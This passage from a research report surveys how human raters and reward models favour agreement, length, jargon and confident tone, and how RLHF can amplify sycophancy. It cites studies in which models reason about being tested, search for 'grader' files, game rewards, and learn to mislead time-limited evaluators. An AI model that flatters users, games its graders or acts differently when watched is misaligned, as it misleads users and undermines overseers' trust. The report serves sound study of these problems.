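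Later, more realistic training weakened these effects considerably. After the model trained on a production mix of example conversations, the documents no longer had a significant effect on political sycophancy. Some effect remained after reinforcement learning aimed at making the model helpful, honest and harmless. The two sets of documents were also very large, at about 92 million and 150 million tokens (word fragments), and were more about Claude's own character than its graders' tastes. They are at best an indirect test of how knowing about graders affects a model.

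In a follow-up, Hu and colleagues put models through a toy exercise that rewarded gaming the task. The models had all reasoned very little about reward before the exercise. Afterwards, all of them gamed the task more, but those that had read about the reward-maximising Claude reasoned about reward considerably more than the rest. Their reading had seemed to have almost no effect until the rewards favoured using that knowledge.

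This fits the argument of *Demand characteristics*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. In psychology, the term describes how subjects guess an experiment's purpose and behave accordingly. The essay argues that language models already know about human feedback, reward models and alignment tests when training begins, because they have read about them. If guessing what a grader is looking for leads to higher scores, training will reinforce the guessing, whether or not the model wants reward. The essay's main evidence comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which an experimental model reasoned about being tested far more often late in its reinforcement learning than early on. In some samples the model tried to remember which research group might have designed the task, and in others it searched for files with names like "grader".

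If the essay is right, hiding names and profiles leaves most of the relevant knowledge in place. The essay considers removing that knowledge from the training text, but this would deprive the model of useful knowledge, much as Cotra warned.

A model can end up serving its graders even without invented documents. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model became willing to do serious harm to satisfy a grader, yet seemed well behaved in tests with no clear grader.

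This suggests that training on human ratings that share one bias might lead a model to cater to others. Suppose that training rewards a model for agreeing with users, and that the model has also read that people like long, confident answers. It might start giving such answers before any rater had rewarded length or confidence. The chocolate recipes show that this kind of generalization is possible, under conditions set up to produce it. Real training partly checks it, because raters keep scoring the answers and will mark down the model's wrong guesses about their tastes, though not its right ones.

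## How strongly human raters prefer agreement: the preference datasets

The experiments so far used simulated users, a formula or invented biases. Developers have published some of their preference data, which records real raters' choices, so researchers can check how often people pick the answer that agrees with the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to make its assistants helpful and harmless. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the part about helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features. Was one more truthful, friendlier, more concise, closer to the user's views? Each feature φ got the value 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether answer A had more of it, answer B did, or neither. The researchers then fitted

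P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the difference in reward written as a sum over features. Each weight α is the number of points of reward a feature is worth when everything else is equal.

The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72 per cent. In the main analysis, matching the user's views was the strongest predictor, ahead of sounding authoritative or empathetic. When the researchers varied the set-up, it remained among the strongest predictors but did not always rank first.

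But even the strongest predictor was fairly weak. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24 points. The method assumes from the start that most weights are close to zero, which guards against flukes but may make real effects look smaller. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win.

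The larger problem is that users are often right. If a user correctly believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a good answer matches that belief, and a rater who prefers it has made no mistake. The regression includes truthfulness as a separate feature, which helps, but it doesn't measure whether the user's claim was right.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They examined the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries each chose the best of four answers.

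The grader was a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and it worked in three steps:

1. It picked out the claims in the user's message and judged how well the evidence supported each one. A claim could be valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or impossible to verify (such as "My boss yelled at me today"). It also noted how open the user seemed to disagreement and how much harm a wrong reply could do.
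2. It placed the answer's treatment of each claim on a scale from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, explicit validation. This is the agreeability score.
3. It combined the two judgements. If an answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, the grader flagged it for inappropriate agreement. If an answer strongly challenged a valid claim, the flag was for inappropriate pushback.

An answer can count as agreeing without saying "yes". In one of the worked examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic answer calls the science "complex and still debated".

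The grader's flags matched the majority view of three of the authors on 275 of 299 test items. In the other 24, it flagged an answer that most of them considered acceptable, so it somewhat overreports sycophancy.

The main measure is the win-loss margin, which is how often the preferred answer had the higher agreeability score minus how often it had the lower one. If raters didn't care about agreement, the margin would be about zero.

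| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin | Equal | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. When two other models did the grading, the margins were still positive, at 7 to 11 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 for Community Alignment. However, any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable only 54 to 61 per cent of the time. Random grading errors would push the margins towards zero, so raters may lean towards agreement more than the table shows.

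Much of the raters' preference for agreement is harmless. On valid factual claims, where raters were right to prefer agreement, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters still clearly favoured the answer that agreed, by 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly favoured the answer that did not agree. These figures may rest on few comparisons, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100. With only 100, chance alone could move a margin by about 15 points either way.

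Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely to be flagged for inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

Those margins are small partly because the two answers usually had the same flag, in 80 to 87 per cent of comparisons. A rater can only reveal a preference about unwarranted agreement when one answer shows it and the other doesn't. The published percentages allow a calculation for those pairs alone, and the same can be done for unwarranted pushback:

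| Dataset | Raters chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Raters chose the answer that wrongly pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

An ideal judge would usually reject both kinds of answer. These raters, especially Arena voters, marked down needless contradiction, but on average they did not mark down needless agreement in any of the three datasets. The figures are rough because the answers in a pair also differ in other ways, some of the flags are wrong, and a grader that flagged at random would produce 50 per cent everywhere. Even so, the raters' preference for agreement looks more worrying than it does from a margin of 2 points alone.

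If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model may still learn to favor agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they studied only the labels and trained no model on them.

### Flattering the person

Many people who ask a chatbot for advice make no checkable claim, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures social sycophancy, defined as protecting the user's self-image too much. An answer can do this by validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, or accepting the user's framing of a problem without question.

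One study compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 advice queries from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. For the advice queries, 38 per cent of preferred answers validated the user, against 33 per cent of rejected ones, and 58 per cent hedged, against 54 per cent. In HH-RLHF, 5 per cent of preferred answers validated the user, against 4 per cent of rejected ones, and 47 per cent hedged, against 41 per cent. In neither group was there a significant difference in how often preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing. UltraFeedback's ratings came from AI models, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, so not all of these preferences are human.

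These differences look tiny beside the gap between finished assistants and human advisers. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested validated advice seekers in 72 per cent of answers, compared with 22 per cent for human advisers, who were mostly Reddit users and newspaper columnists. Either training greatly magnifies a small preference, or much of the validation comes from somewhere else.

Raters may also be harder to please when the advice concerns their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a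 real conflict from their past. The chatbot either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

People who got the flattering version rated its quality higher in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or about 9 to 15 per cent. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. After the live chat, they also rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

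Converting the live-chat ratings into pairwise comparisons makes them easier to compare with the datasets. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around their average. With that spread, a randomly chosen person who got flattery would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who got disapproval about 59 per cent of the time. This is a modest preference, similar to those in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

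It probably overstates how much people prefer flattery to honest advice, because the alternative was so harsh. In the live chat, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The experiments had no neutral version, though the researchers say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

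*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral option. In one of its studies, 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

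This supports the idea that raters reward agreement because it feels kind, even when they don't think it is better advice. The wording of the question could therefore matter. A developer who asks raters "Which would you rather talk to?" may get more ratings that favor flattery than one who asks "Which advice is more useful?"

### Why one pool differs from another

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the raters' role explains much of the gap between datasets. An Arena visitor votes for whichever answer they like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user and chose the more helpful answer. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about differences in values and may have judged more deliberately.

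In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points in conversations where the stakes for the user were low to 16.3 points where they were high. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. One possible explanation is that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers become careful when a mistake could hurt somebody, while Chatbot Arena users with a serious problem of their own want support. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

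Having raters judge answers to their own prompts cannot explain the difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, because *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that Community Alignment's annotators did this too. Language does not seem to be the reason either, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only +0.7. Its American annotators did lean towards agreement, by 10.1 points, when the user had made an invalid factual claim, but they leaned away from it by 14.2 points when the user had made a contested claim about themselves.

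The topics may matter more. In HH-RLHF, 92 per cent of the graded conversations contained a factual claim. In Community Alignment, 59 per cent did, and 37 per cent contained a claim about the user's own character or abilities. *MixDPO* (2026) describes Community Alignment's prompts as meant to draw out value judgements, although *What do Reward Models Memorize?* says that annotators were usually free to choose the topic and were given a ready-made opening prompt only about 2 per cent of the time. But topics cannot fully explain the difference, because the margins differ even for the same kind of claim. For valid factual claims, the margin in Community Alignment was 4.1 points, less than a third of the margin in either of the other two datasets.

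Only an experiment could settle how much the instructions matter: the same pairs of answers, shown to similar people with different instructions. Until somebody runs one, the low figure for Community Alignment is encouraging but hard to explain. (Three of the Meta researchers who found it also helped to build that dataset.)

Developers can also change the rater pool after collecting ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. That result concerns harm, not agreement, but it shows that inconsistent raters' errors lean in a direction and so don't cancel out. A routine decision about whom to exclude can therefore change the bias that raters share.

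Raters might also acquire a shared bias at work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label distressing material under pressure may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Raters who work for the same contractor on the same schedule could develop this preference together. If strain affected a fifth of all labels and made the validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in each of those, an even choice would become 53 to 47 overall, a difference of about 0.12 points of reward.

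Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove that shift, and each new rater would add less information than an independent one. If raters work in groups of 200 and their ratings have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit, and the numbers are illustrative. They have no data from preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and testing whether raters favour validation more after longer exposure would require records that only developers and their contractors hold.

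### How large the shared bias is

Across these studies, the more agreeable answer tends to win between 50 and 59 per cent of the comparisons in which the two answers differ. A 55 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.2 points, and 59 per cent to about 0.36. Any clear difference in quality would outweigh an advantage this small, so agreeableness would decide the outcome mainly when two answers are otherwise close.

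The measured advantage of agreement is what remains after raters have taken quality into account, so where agreement was a mistake, the bias itself must be larger. In the earlier three-rater example, a bonus of 1.5 points for agreement outweighed a one-point loss of quality, and agreement won 62 per cent of the time. HH-RLHF's raters chose the wrongly agreeing answer 58 per cent of the time, a net advantage of about 0.3 points. If the better answer was one point better, their bonus for agreement was about 1.3 points. Nobody has measured the difference in quality, so the data give only the difference between the bonus and the loss of quality. By the same reasoning, the 50 per cent in Community Alignment would mean that the bonus roughly equals the loss, unless the grader's errors have hidden a preference for the better answer.

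An average like this cannot show whether most raters lean slightly or a few lean heavily. It also hides differences that a model could detect from the prompt without knowing anything about the rater. In Chatbot Arena, when a user was wrong but seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5 points, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. When a user was right and didn't want an argument, the margin was +21.8 points. A model trained on those votes could learn to correct users who seem open to criticism and agree with those who don't.

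## Length, formatting and convincing wrong answers

A model can only agree with a user who has expressed an opinion, but it can write a long answer, use bullet points or sound confident whatever the user thinks. If raters reward those habits, hiding the rater does nothing to discourage them. These biases are also easier to study than agreement, because an experimenter can change an answer's length or layout without changing much else.

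### Rewriting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. These features are hard to isolate in ordinary preference data because, for example, a longer answer often contains more information too. So the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add more of one feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original answer, so that both versions would have the traces that rewriting leaves.

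One of their examples is a question about the benefits of exercise. The plain version says that exercise helps maintain a healthy blood pressure and weight. The jargon version uses the term "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic version compliments the user on an insightful question.

The researchers measured skew, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which a model's choice differs from that of most human raters. They applied both measures to four reward models and to three general-purpose models acting as AI judges. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature to provide the human choices. Most voters were paid participants in Britain and the United States, but the researchers themselves voted on the vagueness pairs, which concerned technical research questions.

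| Feature added | People chose it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often than people |

Structure was the only feature people strongly favoured, and they may be right that a list is easier to read. They disliked jargon even more than padding. Reward models chose the vague answer about 61 per cent of the time, far more often than the human judges did.

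The result for sycophancy is evidence against the simple view that people love to be flattered, but this may be partly because nobody in this study was flattered. Participants read a question that somebody else had supposedly asked, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and judged two replies to it. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people talked about their own conflicts, and those whom the chatbot flattered gave it higher ratings. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises similar experiments in which users also trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. If people do judge flattery differently when it is aimed at them, that is a reason to have them rate answers to other people's prompts. Another possible reason for the result is that the rewrites were mild, since GPT-4o was instructed not to go over the top.

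The AI judges GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, although they too were reading somebody else's conversation. A developer who replaces human raters with one of these judges could end up with a stronger bias towards flattery. All of that bias would be shared, because with a single judge there are no differences between raters to average out.

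The human figures are rough. After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, 85 to 98 pairs remained for each feature, so chance alone could move the sycophancy figure by about 11 points either way. Taking the majority of three votes also exaggerates preferences. If all the pairs were alike, the longer answer would need about 39 per cent of single votes to win a majority in 33.7 per cent of pairs, and structure would need about 80 per cent to reach its 90 per cent. Reward models often learn from single votes, so these weaker preferences are more relevant.

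For sycophancy, the published agreement rate implies that all three voters made the same choice in only about 22 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. So there is little sign of a shared preference for or against the flattering version. Individual voters may still have had preferences, but nobody judged more than three pairs in a study, which is too few to distinguish a consistent preference from a passing one.

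### Tastes that the raters do not have

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the reward models in this experiment as trained on records of people's choices, yet the models' scores favoured jargon much more than people do. To find out why, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data shared by all four models. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time.

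People who know a subject tend to use its technical terms, so among natural answers the one with more jargon may often be the better informed. The raters who preferred such answers probably weren't rewarding the jargon itself. But a reward model's training data records which answer won, not why. If jargon and knowledge usually occur together, the model can learn to reward either, and jargon is easier to detect.

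The rewritten pairs separate the two explanations because their jargon comes without extra knowledge. On those pairs, people slightly disfavoured the five features on average, while a reward model clearly favoured them. The features' average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Reward models were also miscalibrated. They picked the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 per cent of the pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50 per cent. A reward model can therefore pick responses with a given feature about as often as people do overall, but in the wrong cases. For jargon and vagueness, disagreement exceeded 50 per cent.

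Splitting a rating into quality, shared bias and personal bias leaves out the reward model's own errors. An assistant trains against the reward model's scores, which contain both those errors and the raters' shared bias. Hiding the rater removes neither. Better raters would reduce the shared bias, but a bias that only the reward model has calls for different training data, such as counterexamples in which the answer with more jargon loses.

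Testing one feature at a time may also understate the problem. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF. They then gave the models four extra facts about each answer: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. The models scored below 0.74 without these facts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best scored 0.84 with them. Each fact had only a weak effect alone, but combinations of them influenced what the models learned. A rater might, for instance, like a long explanation but not a long refusal.

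### Which biases persist in newer reward models

Length is the oldest of these biases. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 example in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model on a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The model learned to write longer but worse answers.

Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older DeBERTa reward model and four newer ones, including the top model in a standard ranking. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions by correctness should rank the correct solution above the wrong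 one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

None of the five did. The older model did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but it chose the correct one much more often when that solution was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data specifically to discourage a preference for longer answers.

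So developers can change a shared bias once they know about it, though they may overshoot. Agreement with users has been harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly when nobody made a suggestion, and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models now backed the user's wrong answer this often:

| Reward model | Backed a wrong suggestion | Backed a right suggestion |
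|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion parameters | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |

Even the best model agreed with a mistaken user on nearly a quarter of the questions for which it had already picked the right answer. The gap between the AllenAI model and the two Skywork models of the same size suggests that training data and method make a large difference. The older model hardly distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones.

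The researchers also found biases that look less like human taste. All five models scored a multiple-choice answer differently depending on where it appeared in the list. Rewards also rose or fell with how closely a text resembled the typical output of particular language models, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with at least some language models. These biases probably come from the make-up of the training data, so a developer who studied only the raters would not find them.

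Most of these tests used questions with a definite right answer, and Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant on the rewards. The size of each bias in a reward model is therefore only a rough guide to how strong it would be in a chatbot.

### Sounding sure

The same researchers tested whether reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others blunt. A sensible judge who knows the subject would rank a blunt correct answer first, a hedged correct one second, a hedged wrong one third and a blunt wrong one last, because a mistake does less harm if it comes with a warning.

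All five reward models reversed the end of that ranking, preferring blunt wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer was the hedged one. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and checked which level earned the most reward. Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence on the questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the confidence level a model favoured and its ability to answer the question was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the worst.

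An assistant trained on such rewards can adopt the simple policy of sounding sure of everything. This is harmless on questions it can answer, but on the rest it gets a higher reward than it would for honestly admitting doubt.

There is less evidence that people share this preference. In the analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues, sounding authoritative ranked second of the 23 features and being better supported by evidence ranked eighteenth, though none had a large effect. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive. A cleaner test would show people the same answer with and without the hedge, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with padding. Fein and colleagues ran that comparison only on reward models, and the case of jargon shows that reward models can favor features that people don't.

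### Higher approval without better answers

A confident tone is one of several things that can make an answer seem right. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training on ratings makes a model better at seeming right than at being right. They used two tasks where they could check answers independently.

In the reading task, the model saw a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Human evaluators then judged its work under a time limit. For reading, 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct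 judgements, so evaluators had a reason to try.

The study used two small models, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek model of the same size for programming. One version of the reading model was trained with a reward model based on public votes in Chatbot Arena, and the other with a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments in the reading task.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
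|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

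These evaluators had played no part in the training, so whatever the model learned must have relied on weaknesses that many people have. The results for individual evaluators support this. Depending on the task and reward, between 71 and 90 per cent of them made more mistakes after the model's training than before, whereas chance would make about half of them worse. This is one of the few experiments in this report that shows a bias across most of a pool, rather than a high average that a few people could have produced.

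The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. In the reading task they used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. They were more confident in some of their mistakes. According to the evaluators' accounts and the researchers' reading, the trained model's wrong arguments were more coherent and seemed better supported, and its wrong programs were harder to follow.

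Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers. These models answered correctly more often, and the evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

In the programming experiment, however, the reward did not come from ratings. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). It therefore imitated these evaluators' judgments well, but the researchers had identified the shared weakness and built it into the reward by hand.

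### When nobody can check the answer

The reading result has drawn a more serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each prompt off at a few hundred tokens, so the model almost never received enough of the passage to answer the question. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 86 to 88 per cent as lacking the information needed. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

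In these conditions the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Training could therefore improve only how the answers sounded. When the critics re-ran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer Llama model that could process the whole passage. The reward model was also given the passage, and the assistant reasoned step by step before answering. The assistant's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the passage accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, but the fall in the original run also depended on other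 details.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that people would judge the repaired model's answers well. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment with simulated users, which Carroll co-authored, found this incentive. The critique distinguishes that kind of training, on users' reactions, from training on paid annotators' judgements.

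The forum version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They answer that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model deliberately, to imitate a person with too little time to check a long text. The critics object that the paper never explained this. (A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but few readers would have noticed.)

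The critics seem right that this was not ordinary training, and the large effects in the reading task shouldn't be used to estimate what commercial training does. But the reply still has a point about raters who can't check answers. A person with three minutes and a 5,000-token passage is in a similar position to a reward model without the passage, and so is a rater judging a legal argument or a long piece of code outside their field. The two experiments suggest that the harm from a shared bias depends heavily on how much of an answer's real quality raters can see. Their preference for correct arguments can counter their taste for plausible ones only when they can tell which arguments are correct.

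### Confirming a misconception or correcting it

In an earlier experiment, Sharma and colleagues varied how hard a falsehood was to spot. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". In each prompt, a user stated one of them and asked for a comment. One reply argued for the misconception as convincingly as possible, and another corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers compared the replies for each misconception, giving 1,330 votes.

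The crowdworkers were not the people who supposedly held the belief, and they were not allowed to look anything up. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, assigned to each statement being true, as a rough guide to how believable people would find it.

The preference model used in training Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices, showed a similar pattern. It usually favoured the explained correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the convincing confirmation 45 per cent of the time. When the correction was only a statement such as "I don't think that's right", with no explanation, the model chose the confirmation 95 per cent of the time.

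Much of that 95 per cent may reflect a preference for detail rather than sycophancy. The confirmation was a full paragraph with reasons, while the bare correction was a single short sentence, so a preference model that simply scored detailed answers higher would have made the same choice. Explaining the correction reversed the result for most misconceptions, so an assistant can often be both honest and highly rated if it explains why the user is wrong.

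The difficult end of the scale is less reliable than it looks. Sharma and colleagues call the collection a proof of concept and admit that some of the statements may be true. Others are debatable, such as the claim that "anti-obesity efforts are driven primarily by public health concerns". A rater who prefers a reply that agrees with this claim hasn't clearly made a mistake.

Still, the trend with difficulty matters for anyone who hopes to fix ratings by collecting more of them. Suppose each rater independently has a 30 per cent chance of believing a convincing falsehood. A majority of five raters would then believe it only about 16 per cent of the time. If a more persuasive falsehood raised each rater's chance to 60 per cent, the majority would believe it about 68 per cent of the time, so extra raters would make the label worse.

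## How a small preference for agreement becomes a large one

In the preference datasets, the more agreeable answer won between 50 and 59 per cent of the comparisons in which the two answers differed. If training only copied that preference, a model would agree with mistaken users slightly too often, but training can also exaggerate it. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a model more agreeable in this way and when it makes it less agreeable.

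### What training does with a gap in reward

The training objective described earlier, average reward minus a charge for drifting from the starting model, has an exact solution. For a prompt x, the ideal trained model gives answer y the probability

P_trained(y) = P_start(y) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z, the average weight, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. As before, β is the optimisation pressure.

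Now let A equal 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. The formula implies

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the answers the starting model would give. Training increases agreement exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers already carry more weight on average than corrections do.

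Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If every correction has a reward of 0 and every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.20, then at β = 1 a correction has a weight of 1 and an agreeing answer has a weight of about 1.22. If the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, the average weight is about 1.07, and the new probability of agreement is 0.3 × 1.22 / 1.07, or about 34 per cent.

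Each further point of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.22 again, much as interest compounds:

| β | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |

The two columns differ only in whether the raters' preference is just above or just below one half. Training on ratings can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the bias in the comparisons. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) interprets the result the same way.

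A model that starts out agreeing half of the time shows where the exaggeration begins. At β = 1 it would agree 55 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the raters choose agreement. At β = 10 it would agree 88 per cent of the time. (In their own calculations, Shapira and colleagues used values of β from 1 to 100.)

The effect also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues point out that it nearly vanishes when the model is almost certain of its answer whatever the user thinks. But strong pressure can still increase a small tendency to agree. In the same example, a model that agreed only 2 per cent of the time would agree 13 per cent of the time at β = 10.

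### When some answers are much better than others

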